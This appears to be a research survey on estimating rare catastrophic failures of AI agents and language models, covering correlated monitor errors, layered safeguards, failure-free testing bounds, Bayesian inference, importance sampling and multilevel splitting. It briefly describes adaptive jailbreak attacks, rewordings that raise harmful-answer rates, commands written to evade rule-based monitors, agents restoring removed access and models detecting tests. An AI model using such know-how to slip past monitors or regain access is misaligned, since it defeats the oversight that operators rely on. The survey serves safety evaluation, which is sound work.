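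The assumption of one miss in 1,000 is therefore optimistic for safeguards like these, at least on Yang's test actions. Yang's figures also count an action as caught if the judge referred it to a person. One judge referred so many actions that its miss rate would be 1.4% if people stopped all of them and 9.8% if they stopped none.

Simple rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set covering cloud infrastructure and related work, which the rules were not written for. Adding cloud rules lowered the rule set's overall miss rate but caught none of the actions that all three judges had missed. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that avoids them, and Yang did not test attackers who adapt.

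It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognize, and Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in grading tasks even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Agreement among judges can't reveal the problem by itself. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating error rates without known correct answers typically assume independent errors, so they fail when models share errors.

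### A three-layer architecture

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of safeguards in sequence. The first checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks whether the agent may act in the current situation, and the third controls the action as it happens. Each layer guarantees a property with a stated probability, and the next layer assumes that property holds. They argue that one check can't replace all three because the information needed for each becomes available at different times.

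Their example is a robot that brings water to residents of a care home. The layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which are illustrative values loosely based on published tests of similar components. Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are those probabilities, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the failures of the layers:

| Calculation | Probability that the task is safe |
|---|---|
| B1: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 | 0.770 |
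| B2: B1 plus the probability that each pair of layers fails together | 0.830 |
| B3: 1 − P(F₁ or F₂ or F₃) | 0.826 |
| B4: p₁ × P(layer 2 holds, given 1) × P(layer 3 holds, given 1 and 2) | 0.857 |

B1 is the lowest value that the three probabilities allow, whatever the dependence between the layers. B2 is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues call it a lower bound, as they do B1. It doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together, and in their example it exceeds the exact value from B3. B4 is also exact and should equal B3, but the two differ because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent.

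The robot's task is unsafe 14% to 23% of the time, more than 100 million times the one in a billion from the fleet example. Part of the gap reflects severity, since entering a room during a rest period counts as a failure here. The structure also matters because all three layers have to hold, so their failures combine through an OR gate and the probabilities add up. To keep the total below one in a billion, each layer could fail only about three times in ten billion. If any one layer could prevent the harm by itself, the same failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% would multiply to 0.04%, assuming independence.

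Correlation between failures has opposite effects in the two structures. If every layer has to hold, overlapping failures make a catastrophe less likely for fixed layer failure probabilities, because fewer tasks have any failure. If the layers back each other up, overlap makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer therefore has to know which structure applies to tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

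### Meeting an unreachable target

Testing can't realistically confirm an allowance of nine failures in 100 million, since that would take about 33 million high-stakes tasks without a failure, or 330 years of the fleet's high-stakes work. But the agent's failure rate is only one of four factors in the yearly total:

catastrophes per year = tasks × high-stakes share × agent failure probability × share that gets through

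Cutting any one of them to a tenth has the same effect on the total, but the cuts differ in how hard they are to make and how easily an operator can confirm them.

Removing permissions is usually the best place to start. If the agent needs dangerous access in only one task in a million instead of one in 10,000, its allowance rises from nine in 100 million to nine in a million. The operator can check access settings and logs without predicting what the model will do. The gain is smaller if the remaining tasks are the ones where the agent is most likely to fail, and it disappears if the agent can find a password and restore its own access. Bensalem and colleagues' second layer applies the same idea during a task by limiting which tools the agent can use and how long it can work before a checkpoint.

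Cutting the number of tasks is just as easy to confirm, but reducing risk a hundredfold this way means giving up 99% of the work. If people take over that work, their mistakes also have to be counted.

Making actions reversible adds a safeguard for when the agent and its monitors fail. A database could keep deleted records for 30 days, or a bank could delay large transfers. Operators can practice recovery, and 300 successful restorations in a row would show with 95% confidence that recovery fails no more than about 1% of the time under the practiced conditions. Someone still has to notice the damage before the records are erased or the transfer goes through, and recovery can't undo a leak of private data or an injury.

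Improving the agent reduces risk without taking away useful access, but these improvements are the hardest to confirm. They may also bring more common-cause failures, if the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues found among accurate models also occur between agents and their monitors. Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often, but the share of its failures that also defeat the safeguards rises from 1% to 5%. Catastrophes would then be only about half as frequent.

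These measures work best together. If the operator removes 99% of the dangerous access and can reverse 99% of the remaining harmful actions, the agent can be allowed to fail once in about 1,100 high-stakes tasks. Confirming that rate would take roughly 3,300 tasks without a failure, compared with 33 million without either measure. These numbers hold only if whatever defeats the monitors doesn't also prevent recovery, and only for harm that people can undo. A leak of medical records can't be undone, so its allowance would be nine failures per million tasks.

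## How much failure-free testing a limit requires

The figures of 3,300 and 33 million tasks come from the same short calculation. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% bound is the failure probability p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a clean result, equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

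When some tests do end in failure, the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives an exact bound. After k failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. The number of tests needed to show with 95% confidence that an agent meets a limit is therefore:

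| Failures during the test | Limit of one in 1,000 | Limit of one in a million | Limit of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million | 3 billion |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million | 6.3 billion |
| 10 | 17,000 | 17 million | 17 billion |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans three million tests without a failure, but extends the test to 4.7 million if one failure occurs, would pass an agent exactly at the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

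An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit. A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject an agent that meets the limit. With 17 million tests and ten failures allowed, the agent at half the limit passes 77% of the time.

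### Thirty years for one in a million

The fleet in the earlier example performs 100,000 high-stakes tasks a year, and its agent is allowed to fail on at most one in a million of them. Confirming that the agent meets this limit from real work alone would take three million tasks without a failure, or 30 years. A single failure would extend this to 47 years.

A failure-free first year establishes very little, because it gives a bound of 30 in a million, and an agent that fails ten times as often as the limit allows would have a 37% chance of the same result. Changing the model during the 30 years also restarts the test, unless the developer can show that the change did no harm. If the developer releases a new model every six months, each one performs only 50,000 high-stakes tasks, enough for a bound of 60 in a million.

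### Three versions of the impossibility argument

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in ten billion hours. Their argument has four premises:

- Testers see only whether the software fails, not why.
- An hour of operation takes an hour to test.
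- Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a developer can rarely test more than ten copies at once.
- No mathematical model can replace the missing test time.

With ten copies, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average. Even with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few to separate good software from bad. To reliably distinguish the required failure rate from one ten times higher, the test would have to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

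The fourth premise needs the most defense because engineers had proposed two kinds of model. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

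Other models rely on redundancy. Suppose three versions of a program vote once a second, and each is wrong one time in a million. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if their errors are independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they aren't. Testing can't confirm that the errors are independent, because coincident failures that occur once in ten million hours would probably not show up in a century of testing. For the same reason, testing can't confirm that an agent's safeguards fail independently.

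Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what each kind of evidence can add to an observer's confidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

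The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For example, it must run for a billion hours without failure before an observer can give it even odds of running for another billion.

Their other premises concern evidence from outside the test:

- Debugging brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.
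- A good track record supports only modest claims. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.
- Combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements need.

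Extremely reliable software may exist, but the argument shows that nobody could know a program was that reliable before a great deal of use. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A failure-free test of the SIL 4 limit, one failure in 100 million hours, would take 34,000 years on a single machine.

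Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time did this by never assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Removing an agent's permissions and making its actions reversible follow the same principle.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the argument to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

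That is the easiest version of the question, since even a good car will eventually be in a fatal crash. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, with a one-in-five chance that the test misses the difference. If the car is only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

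The same formula applies to agents, and a fixed limit is much easier to check than a claim that an agent is slightly safer than people. If human workers made one catastrophic mistake per million high-stakes tasks, showing that an agent was 20% safer would take about 124 million tasks, roughly 40 times as many as showing that it meets a limit of one in a million.

Kalra and Paddock assume that only miles on real roads count, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the test fleet is small. Their result is less discouraging for injuries. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the test vehicles match them. The same fleet could drive that far in two months.

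### What cheap parallel testing changes

Butler and Finelli described an exception to their argument. If software receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, only 16 days of testing would meet their requirement. They set this case aside because a flight-control system handles about ten inputs a second.

Agents are closer to the exception. Suppose a high-stakes task takes half an hour, and a developer can run 10,000 copies of the agent at once, each in a sealed-off replica of a real system. Three million tests would then take about six days and, at $1 each, cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford for every release. Verifying a limit of one in a billion would still be impractical, since the tests would take 17 years and cost $3 billion.

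So the premises about real-time testing and expensive copies no longer hold for agents, at least for limits down to about one in a million. But making the limit ten times stricter still requires ten times as many tests, unless the developer makes rare failures more common during testing and then corrects for the increase. The tests must also resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if a model can detect that it is being tested.

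In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is right. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

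For agents, the oracle is usually a program or another language model, and it both misses catastrophic actions and flags safe ones. If it detects only half of all catastrophic actions, the bound after n clean tests doubles to 6/n. If it can't detect some kind of harm at all, no number of tests will reveal that harm. An oracle that wrongly flags one safe task in 10,000 would produce 300 false alarms in three million tests, and people would have to investigate every one.

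Even when tests are cheap to run, it is hard to make them independent. A developer might build 1,000 different replicas and run the agent 3,000 times in each, three million tests in all. Suppose the agent always fails in one real situation in 5,000 and never fails in the others. Its true failure rate is then 200 in a million, but there is an 82% chance that none of the replicas contains a situation where it fails, so that all three million tests are clean. Repeated runs do reveal failures that depend on the random sampling of the model's output. For failures that depend on the situation, however, the n in the rule of three is the number of different situations, so this test supports a bound of only three in 1,000.

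Creating a test situation therefore often takes more effort than running the agent in it. Language models can easily write new situations, but a thousand variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a single test.

### Adding prior evidence

The calculations so far leave out what the developer knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution. Here, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the agent meets the limit, given the prior and the results, whereas in the rule of three it means that an agent over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

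A prior chosen for convenience can build in conclusions that the testing doesn't support. Suppose an assessor assigns equal probability to each tenfold range of failure rates, so that a rate between one in ten and one in 100 is as likely as one between one in a billion and one in ten billion. If the full range runs from one in a trillion to certain failure, the initial probability that the agent meets a limit of one in a million is 50%. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, that probability rises to 88%. Most of the increase comes from the prior's assumption that extremely low failure rates are plausible, which the assessor may have no evidence for.

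Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring assessors to state only beliefs they can defend. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in ten million and claim nothing more about its value. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to self-driving cars and to tests with some failures.

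Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit, which is higher than ε. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. An agent just above the limit is the unacceptable agent most likely to survive the test, so clean results do the least to rule it out. The posterior confidence that the agent meets the limit is then at least

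θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the assessor who spread belief evenly across powers of ten, θ is 42% at an ε of one in ten million. If the assessor can defend only that part of the prior, the confidence after 100,000 clean tasks is 44% rather than 88%.

With the same ε and a limit of one in a million, the number of clean tasks required for 95% posterior confidence depends heavily on θ:

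| Prior confidence (θ) | Clean tasks required | Years at 100,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 57 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 33 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 17 |
| 90% | 830,000 | 8 |
| 94% | 210,000 | 2 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence can finish testing in 8 years instead of 30, but the testing adds little to that confidence. One year without failures raises it only to 90.8%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in 1993. To believe after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program had a 50% chance of running a million more without failure, an observer had to be almost that confident before the test.

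A single failure in testing can remove most of the confidence gained from a strong prior. Suppose the assessor also states that no agent could fail less often than once in a billion tasks. If one of the 830,000 tasks then ends in failure, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 2%. It drops this far because the worst prior now puts the good agent at one failure in a billion tasks, and such an agent would hardly ever fail during a test of this length. An assessor who could justify a more detailed prior would lose less confidence.

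The method's value therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a θ of 90% or more. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify them without relying on machine learning. They also suggest using the share of similar systems with similar evidence that turned out to be safe. For an AI agent, a permission check or a backup system can have a track record of this kind, but the model itself has almost none. If ten earlier models had all met the limit, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a θ of about 92%. But showing that each one met it would first take three million clean tasks per model.

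Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that missing detail in failure records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to compensate with cautious assumptions. For example, a car's safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but the log may say only that it failed. Operators of agents have the same reason to record whether a monitor blocked a safe action or let a dangerous one through.

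### Bounds on catastrophic conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound how often language models give catastrophic responses in conversation. The study counts a response as catastrophic if it reveals how to do something such as build a bomb or synthesize a toxin. This is much broader than catastrophic behavior by an agent, because a response counts even if nobody acts on it.

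They took 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime from a public benchmark. For each, language models wrote questions that were related to the request but milder, and the researchers kept 100 of them. A conversation consists of five of these questions in a row. Wang and colleagues defined four distributions over such conversations:

- Random questions, each with a 20% chance of carrying a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to defeat the model's safety training.
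- Chains in which each question is similar in meaning to the one before.
- The same kind of chain, but with a last question close to the harmful request.
- An adaptive attack, which tends to move closer to the harmful request after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

For each request and distribution they sampled 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any response was catastrophic. The median 95% intervals for the adaptive attack were:

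| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0.0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.6% to 40.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.2% to 48.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 45.2% to 73.5% | 56.5% to 83.0% |

The highest median was for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with random questions and jailbreaks, at 72% to 94%. All six date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

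The lower bounds are the useful part of these results, because fifty conversations are enough to show that a model fails often. Sampling whole conversations also exposed failures that single questions missed. In 157 of 160 cases for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound was more than five percentage points higher than the success rate of the same questions asked one at a time.

The upper bounds are almost useless for assessing rare failures. The lowest in the table, 7.1%, is the result when all 50 conversations are clean. It is higher than the 5.8% from the one-sided formula because the method uses a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. An upper bound of one in a million would require 3.7 million clean conversations for each combination of request and distribution, or about a billion for one model across all 272 combinations.

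The intervals also cover only sampling error, so they leave out mistakes by GPT-4o. They apply to these artificial conversations, not to what real users or attackers type. With 272 intervals per model, up to about 14 could miss the true value by chance even if everything else were right.

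## Estimating rare failures by sampling them more often

Showing that an agent fails at most once in a million tasks takes about three million tests without a failure, and those tests don't show how the agent fails. Importance sampling gets more information from each test. The tester draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the change.

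Let p(x) be the probability that the real agent produces a particular run x, and q(x) its probability in the altered distribution. Let h(x) equal 1 if the run is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After N runs from the altered distribution, the estimate is

P̂(failure) = (1/N) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The weight is the ratio p/q. If the alteration made a failure 100,000 times as likely, that failure counts as one hundred-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as every failure the real agent can produce has some chance of appearing in the altered distribution.

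Suppose the real agent fails once in a million runs. The altered one fails once in ten, and every kind of failure is 100,000 times as likely as before. In 1,000 runs:

- Real agent: 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001 expected failures, so the test will almost certainly show none.
- Altered agent: about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, which gives (100 × 10⁻⁵)/1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The standard error of the second estimate is about 9.5% of its value. Direct sampling would need 111 million runs to be as precise.

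A tester can pick dangerous inputs more often than users would, or keep the input fixed and sample outputs from a version of the model that answers badly more often. The second approach estimates per-input risk, the probability that one fixed input produces the failure when the model's output is sampled at random.

### Failures that the altered distribution misses

The estimate can be far too low if the alteration makes some failures common but leaves others rare. Suppose the agent can destroy a database in two ways. It issues a delete command once in ten million runs, and it overwrites the data with an old copy nine times in ten million, so the total is again one in a million. The altered agent issues the delete command once in ten runs but overwrites the data only once in ten million.

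A test of 1,000 altered runs will contain about 100 deletions, each with a weight of one in a million, and almost certainly no overwriting. The estimate is then one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. It also looks precise, because the standard error calculated from the observed failures is about 10% of the estimate.

The estimate is still unbiased, because rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average. In about one in 10,000 such tests, an overwriting will appear with a weight of nine, and the estimate will jump to nearly 1%, or 9,000 times the true rate. But a developer runs the test only once, so the estimate will usually be too low.

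Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If P is the true failure probability and r is the failure rate in the altered distribution, then

(standard error / P)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The first term is large when failures are still rare after the alteration. D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures, and is zero if the alteration multiplies them all by the same factor. In the database example, D is about 810,000. Reaching a standard error of 9.5% would take about 900 million runs, eight times as many as direct sampling.

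The tester can't rely on the same runs to reveal the problem, because most of the information about D comes from the neglected failures, which hardly ever turn up. In a small artificial example, Yang and colleagues show that most samples miss the neglected region entirely and give an estimate of D that is far too low.

A tester can rule out the wild overestimates by drawing half of the runs from the real agent and computing the weights for the mixture, because no weight can then exceed two. But 500 runs of the real agent are very unlikely to include an overwriting. If none of them fails, the only upper bound that holds without assumptions about the altered agent is the 0.6% given by the rule of three. Importance sampling therefore produces much better estimates than direct testing when the alteration covers the failures well, but it doesn't produce a confidence bound that a skeptic has to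 accept.

### Harmful answers from five open models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to harmful requests. They first sampled directly to find out how often models that normally refuse will eventually comply. They took 313 requests from a public benchmark, added no jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five open models. They used an automatic judge to identify harmful answers.

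| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answers in the first column came from always choosing the model's most likely next token (a word or part of one). Based on such answers alone, four of the five models would seem nearly safe, and the second and third would be indistinguishable. Taking more samples can even reverse a ranking, as when Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per request.

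Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result makes an error rate that high unlikely. If the judge erred equally often for every model, that result would limit its error rate to at most about two in 100,000, which would account for no more than 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 74 percentage points.

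Angell and colleagues made their importance-sampling estimates by sampling from a version of each model altered to fail more often. These estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a per-input risk of about one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions. Sampling from the altered versions did at least as well as direct sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage for flattery, the rarer behavior.

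The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. In 10,000 direct samples, a request with a risk of one in 10,000 produces about one harmful answer, and the 95% interval around a single failure runs from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. An estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low and still agree with the direct-sampling result. The comparison also leaves out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the requests the models handled best.

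A test of Angell and colleagues' method by another group was less favorable. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a small story-writing model continue the opening of a children's story and measured how often the continuation was toxic. From just over a million direct samples, they estimated the probability at 1.24 in 100,000. They then ran Angell and colleagues' method 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time. The estimates averaged 1.67 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have a standard deviation of about 2.94 in 100,000, so on this task the altered model gave less precise estimates than the original model.

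Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and this result comes from one prompt and a much smaller model than those in the original study. It still shows that a 10- to 20-fold saving on one task doesn't guarantee any saving on another. On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the method's average estimates were 31% and 44% too low in two categories and more than twice the true value in a third.

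The same researchers also found a practical case of neglected failures. They set up the method for stories above a high toxicity threshold, and its estimate was within about 3% of the true probability. When they lowered the threshold and reused the samples, the true probability rose to 2.89 in 10,000, but the estimate rose only to 1.21 in 10,000, because the altered model concentrated on failures that met the original definition. A developer who widens the definition of a catastrophic event therefore has to build a new altered model and sample again.

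### How much the wording matters

A per-input risk applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks, and estimated the risk for every version. Rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's risk rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

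Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect if the estimates are noisy. But sampling directly from the worst wordings quickly produced harmful answers, at rates consistent with the estimates. The very low figures for the original wordings are harder to trust. One, again for Phi-4, is five in a trillion, based on 1,000 samples. Checking it directly would take too many samples to be practical, and an altered model that missed the usual way of failing would also produce a figure this low.

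The high figures matter more for setting a limit. Suppose people phrase a request in 26 equally common ways, and the risk is one in a million for 25 of them and 19% for the last. The average risk is then 0.7%, about 7,000 times what a tester would find by measuring one of the 25 low-risk wordings, however many samples they took. Angell and colleagues also extrapolate from their estimates to forecast the highest risk among untested requests.

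### Reaching one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They chose more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. Many were simple, such as the appearance of a particular token in the output. They used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma 2 (about 2.6 billion). Both are tiny by current standards, but repeating each estimate many times on a larger model would have taken too much compute.

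For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used to build the altered models. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events.

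An error of that size is tolerable if the estimate is far enough below the limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability would be well below the limit even if the estimate were 16 times too low. If the estimate is one in five million, the same error could put the true probability above the limit.

Yang and colleagues' method has an advantage for catastrophic failures because it doesn't need any examples of the failure to start with. Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful output, which can themselves be rare and hard to find. Yang and colleagues instead look for an event that is easier to detect and must accompany the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, this could be the delete command. The chosen event has to occur on every important route to the failure. If an agent can also destroy data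 without a delete command, the search will tend to neglect that route, and the estimate will be too low.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, offer a general framework for estimating the probability of rare outputs and studying what those outputs look like. They start from an ordinary output and repeatedly change part of it, favoring changes that raise a score, so the outputs drift toward the rare event. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories rather than safety failures. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the small size of each change, which makes it hard to reach a kind of output that is unlike its neighbors.

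### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't need an altered model. It treats a rare event as the last in a series of increasingly severe ones, F₁, F₂ and so on up to the failure F, each of which can happen only if the previous one has. The probability of the failure is then a product of larger probabilities:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₖ)

In the most common version, the tester proceeds as follows:

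1. Choose a score that rises as a run comes closer to the failure.
2. Draw N runs at random, and set the first level at the score that the top tenth of them reach.
3. Keep the top tenth and discard the rest. Make small random changes to the survivors, rejecting any change that drops a run below the level, until there are N runs again.
4. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the new runs reach, and repeat step 3.
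5. Stop when at least a tenth of the current runs have reached the failure itself.

If the tester passed k levels and n of the last N runs are failures, the estimate is

P̂(F) = 0.1ᵏ × n/N

With 1,000 runs per level, estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes eight levels that each keep a tenth of the runs, followed by a last set in which about a tenth produce the event. After each level, 900 new runs bring the 100 survivors back up to 1,000, so the total is 1,000 + 8 × 900 = 8,200 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 28% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. In practice, the new runs resemble the survivors they came from, so the error is larger.

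The score has the same role as the altered distribution in importance sampling, and it can fail in the same way. If some failures happen suddenly, from runs with ordinary scores, the tester will discard those runs at the first level and never see the failures. A yes-or-no record of whether the agent deleted the data won't work as a score, because it doesn't show which harmless runs came closest to deleting it.

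Liu and colleagues apply the idea to unfinished text. Their weighted ensemble method generates many answers with the unaltered model, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It sorts them by the model's activations (its internal numbers) early on and by a harm score later. It then copies answers in the small groups and drops some in the large ones, dividing each group's total weight among its members. If ten of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to become harmful, they hold 1% of the weight. The method might turn them into 200 copies, each with a weight of 0.00005. The estimated probability of harm is the total weight of the answers that end up harmful.

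The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, and the samples remain valid if the definition of failure changes. In the test with the lowered toxicity threshold, the best versions came within 2% of the true probability. For the toxic continuations, which had a probability of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the answers by harm score alone was worse than direct sampling. Early in an answer, there may be nothing harmful to score.

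### Overlong output from models behind an interface

Most of these methods require the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. RareTrap applies multilevel splitting to the prompts.

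Splitting requires a tester to be able to change prompts slightly and to know the probability of each one, so RareTrap builds its own reference distribution. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model. Changing the numbers a little gives a related prompt. The prompts look like gibberish, usually a short string of characters from several writing systems with no clear request.

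The study examines two kinds of resource failure, outputs of at least 20,000 tokens and outputs that are almost entirely repetition. Both have a natural score for how close an output is to failure. For example, a longer answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than a short one. Neither failure is catastrophic, and the paper includes no tests on harmful content or actions.

For example, at the high reasoning setting of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens, which became the first level. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Of the 1,000 answers in the last set, 335 reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. At the medium setting, the estimate for a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens was 2.33 in 10,000. Each estimate took 3,700 prompts,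 and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of the required length.

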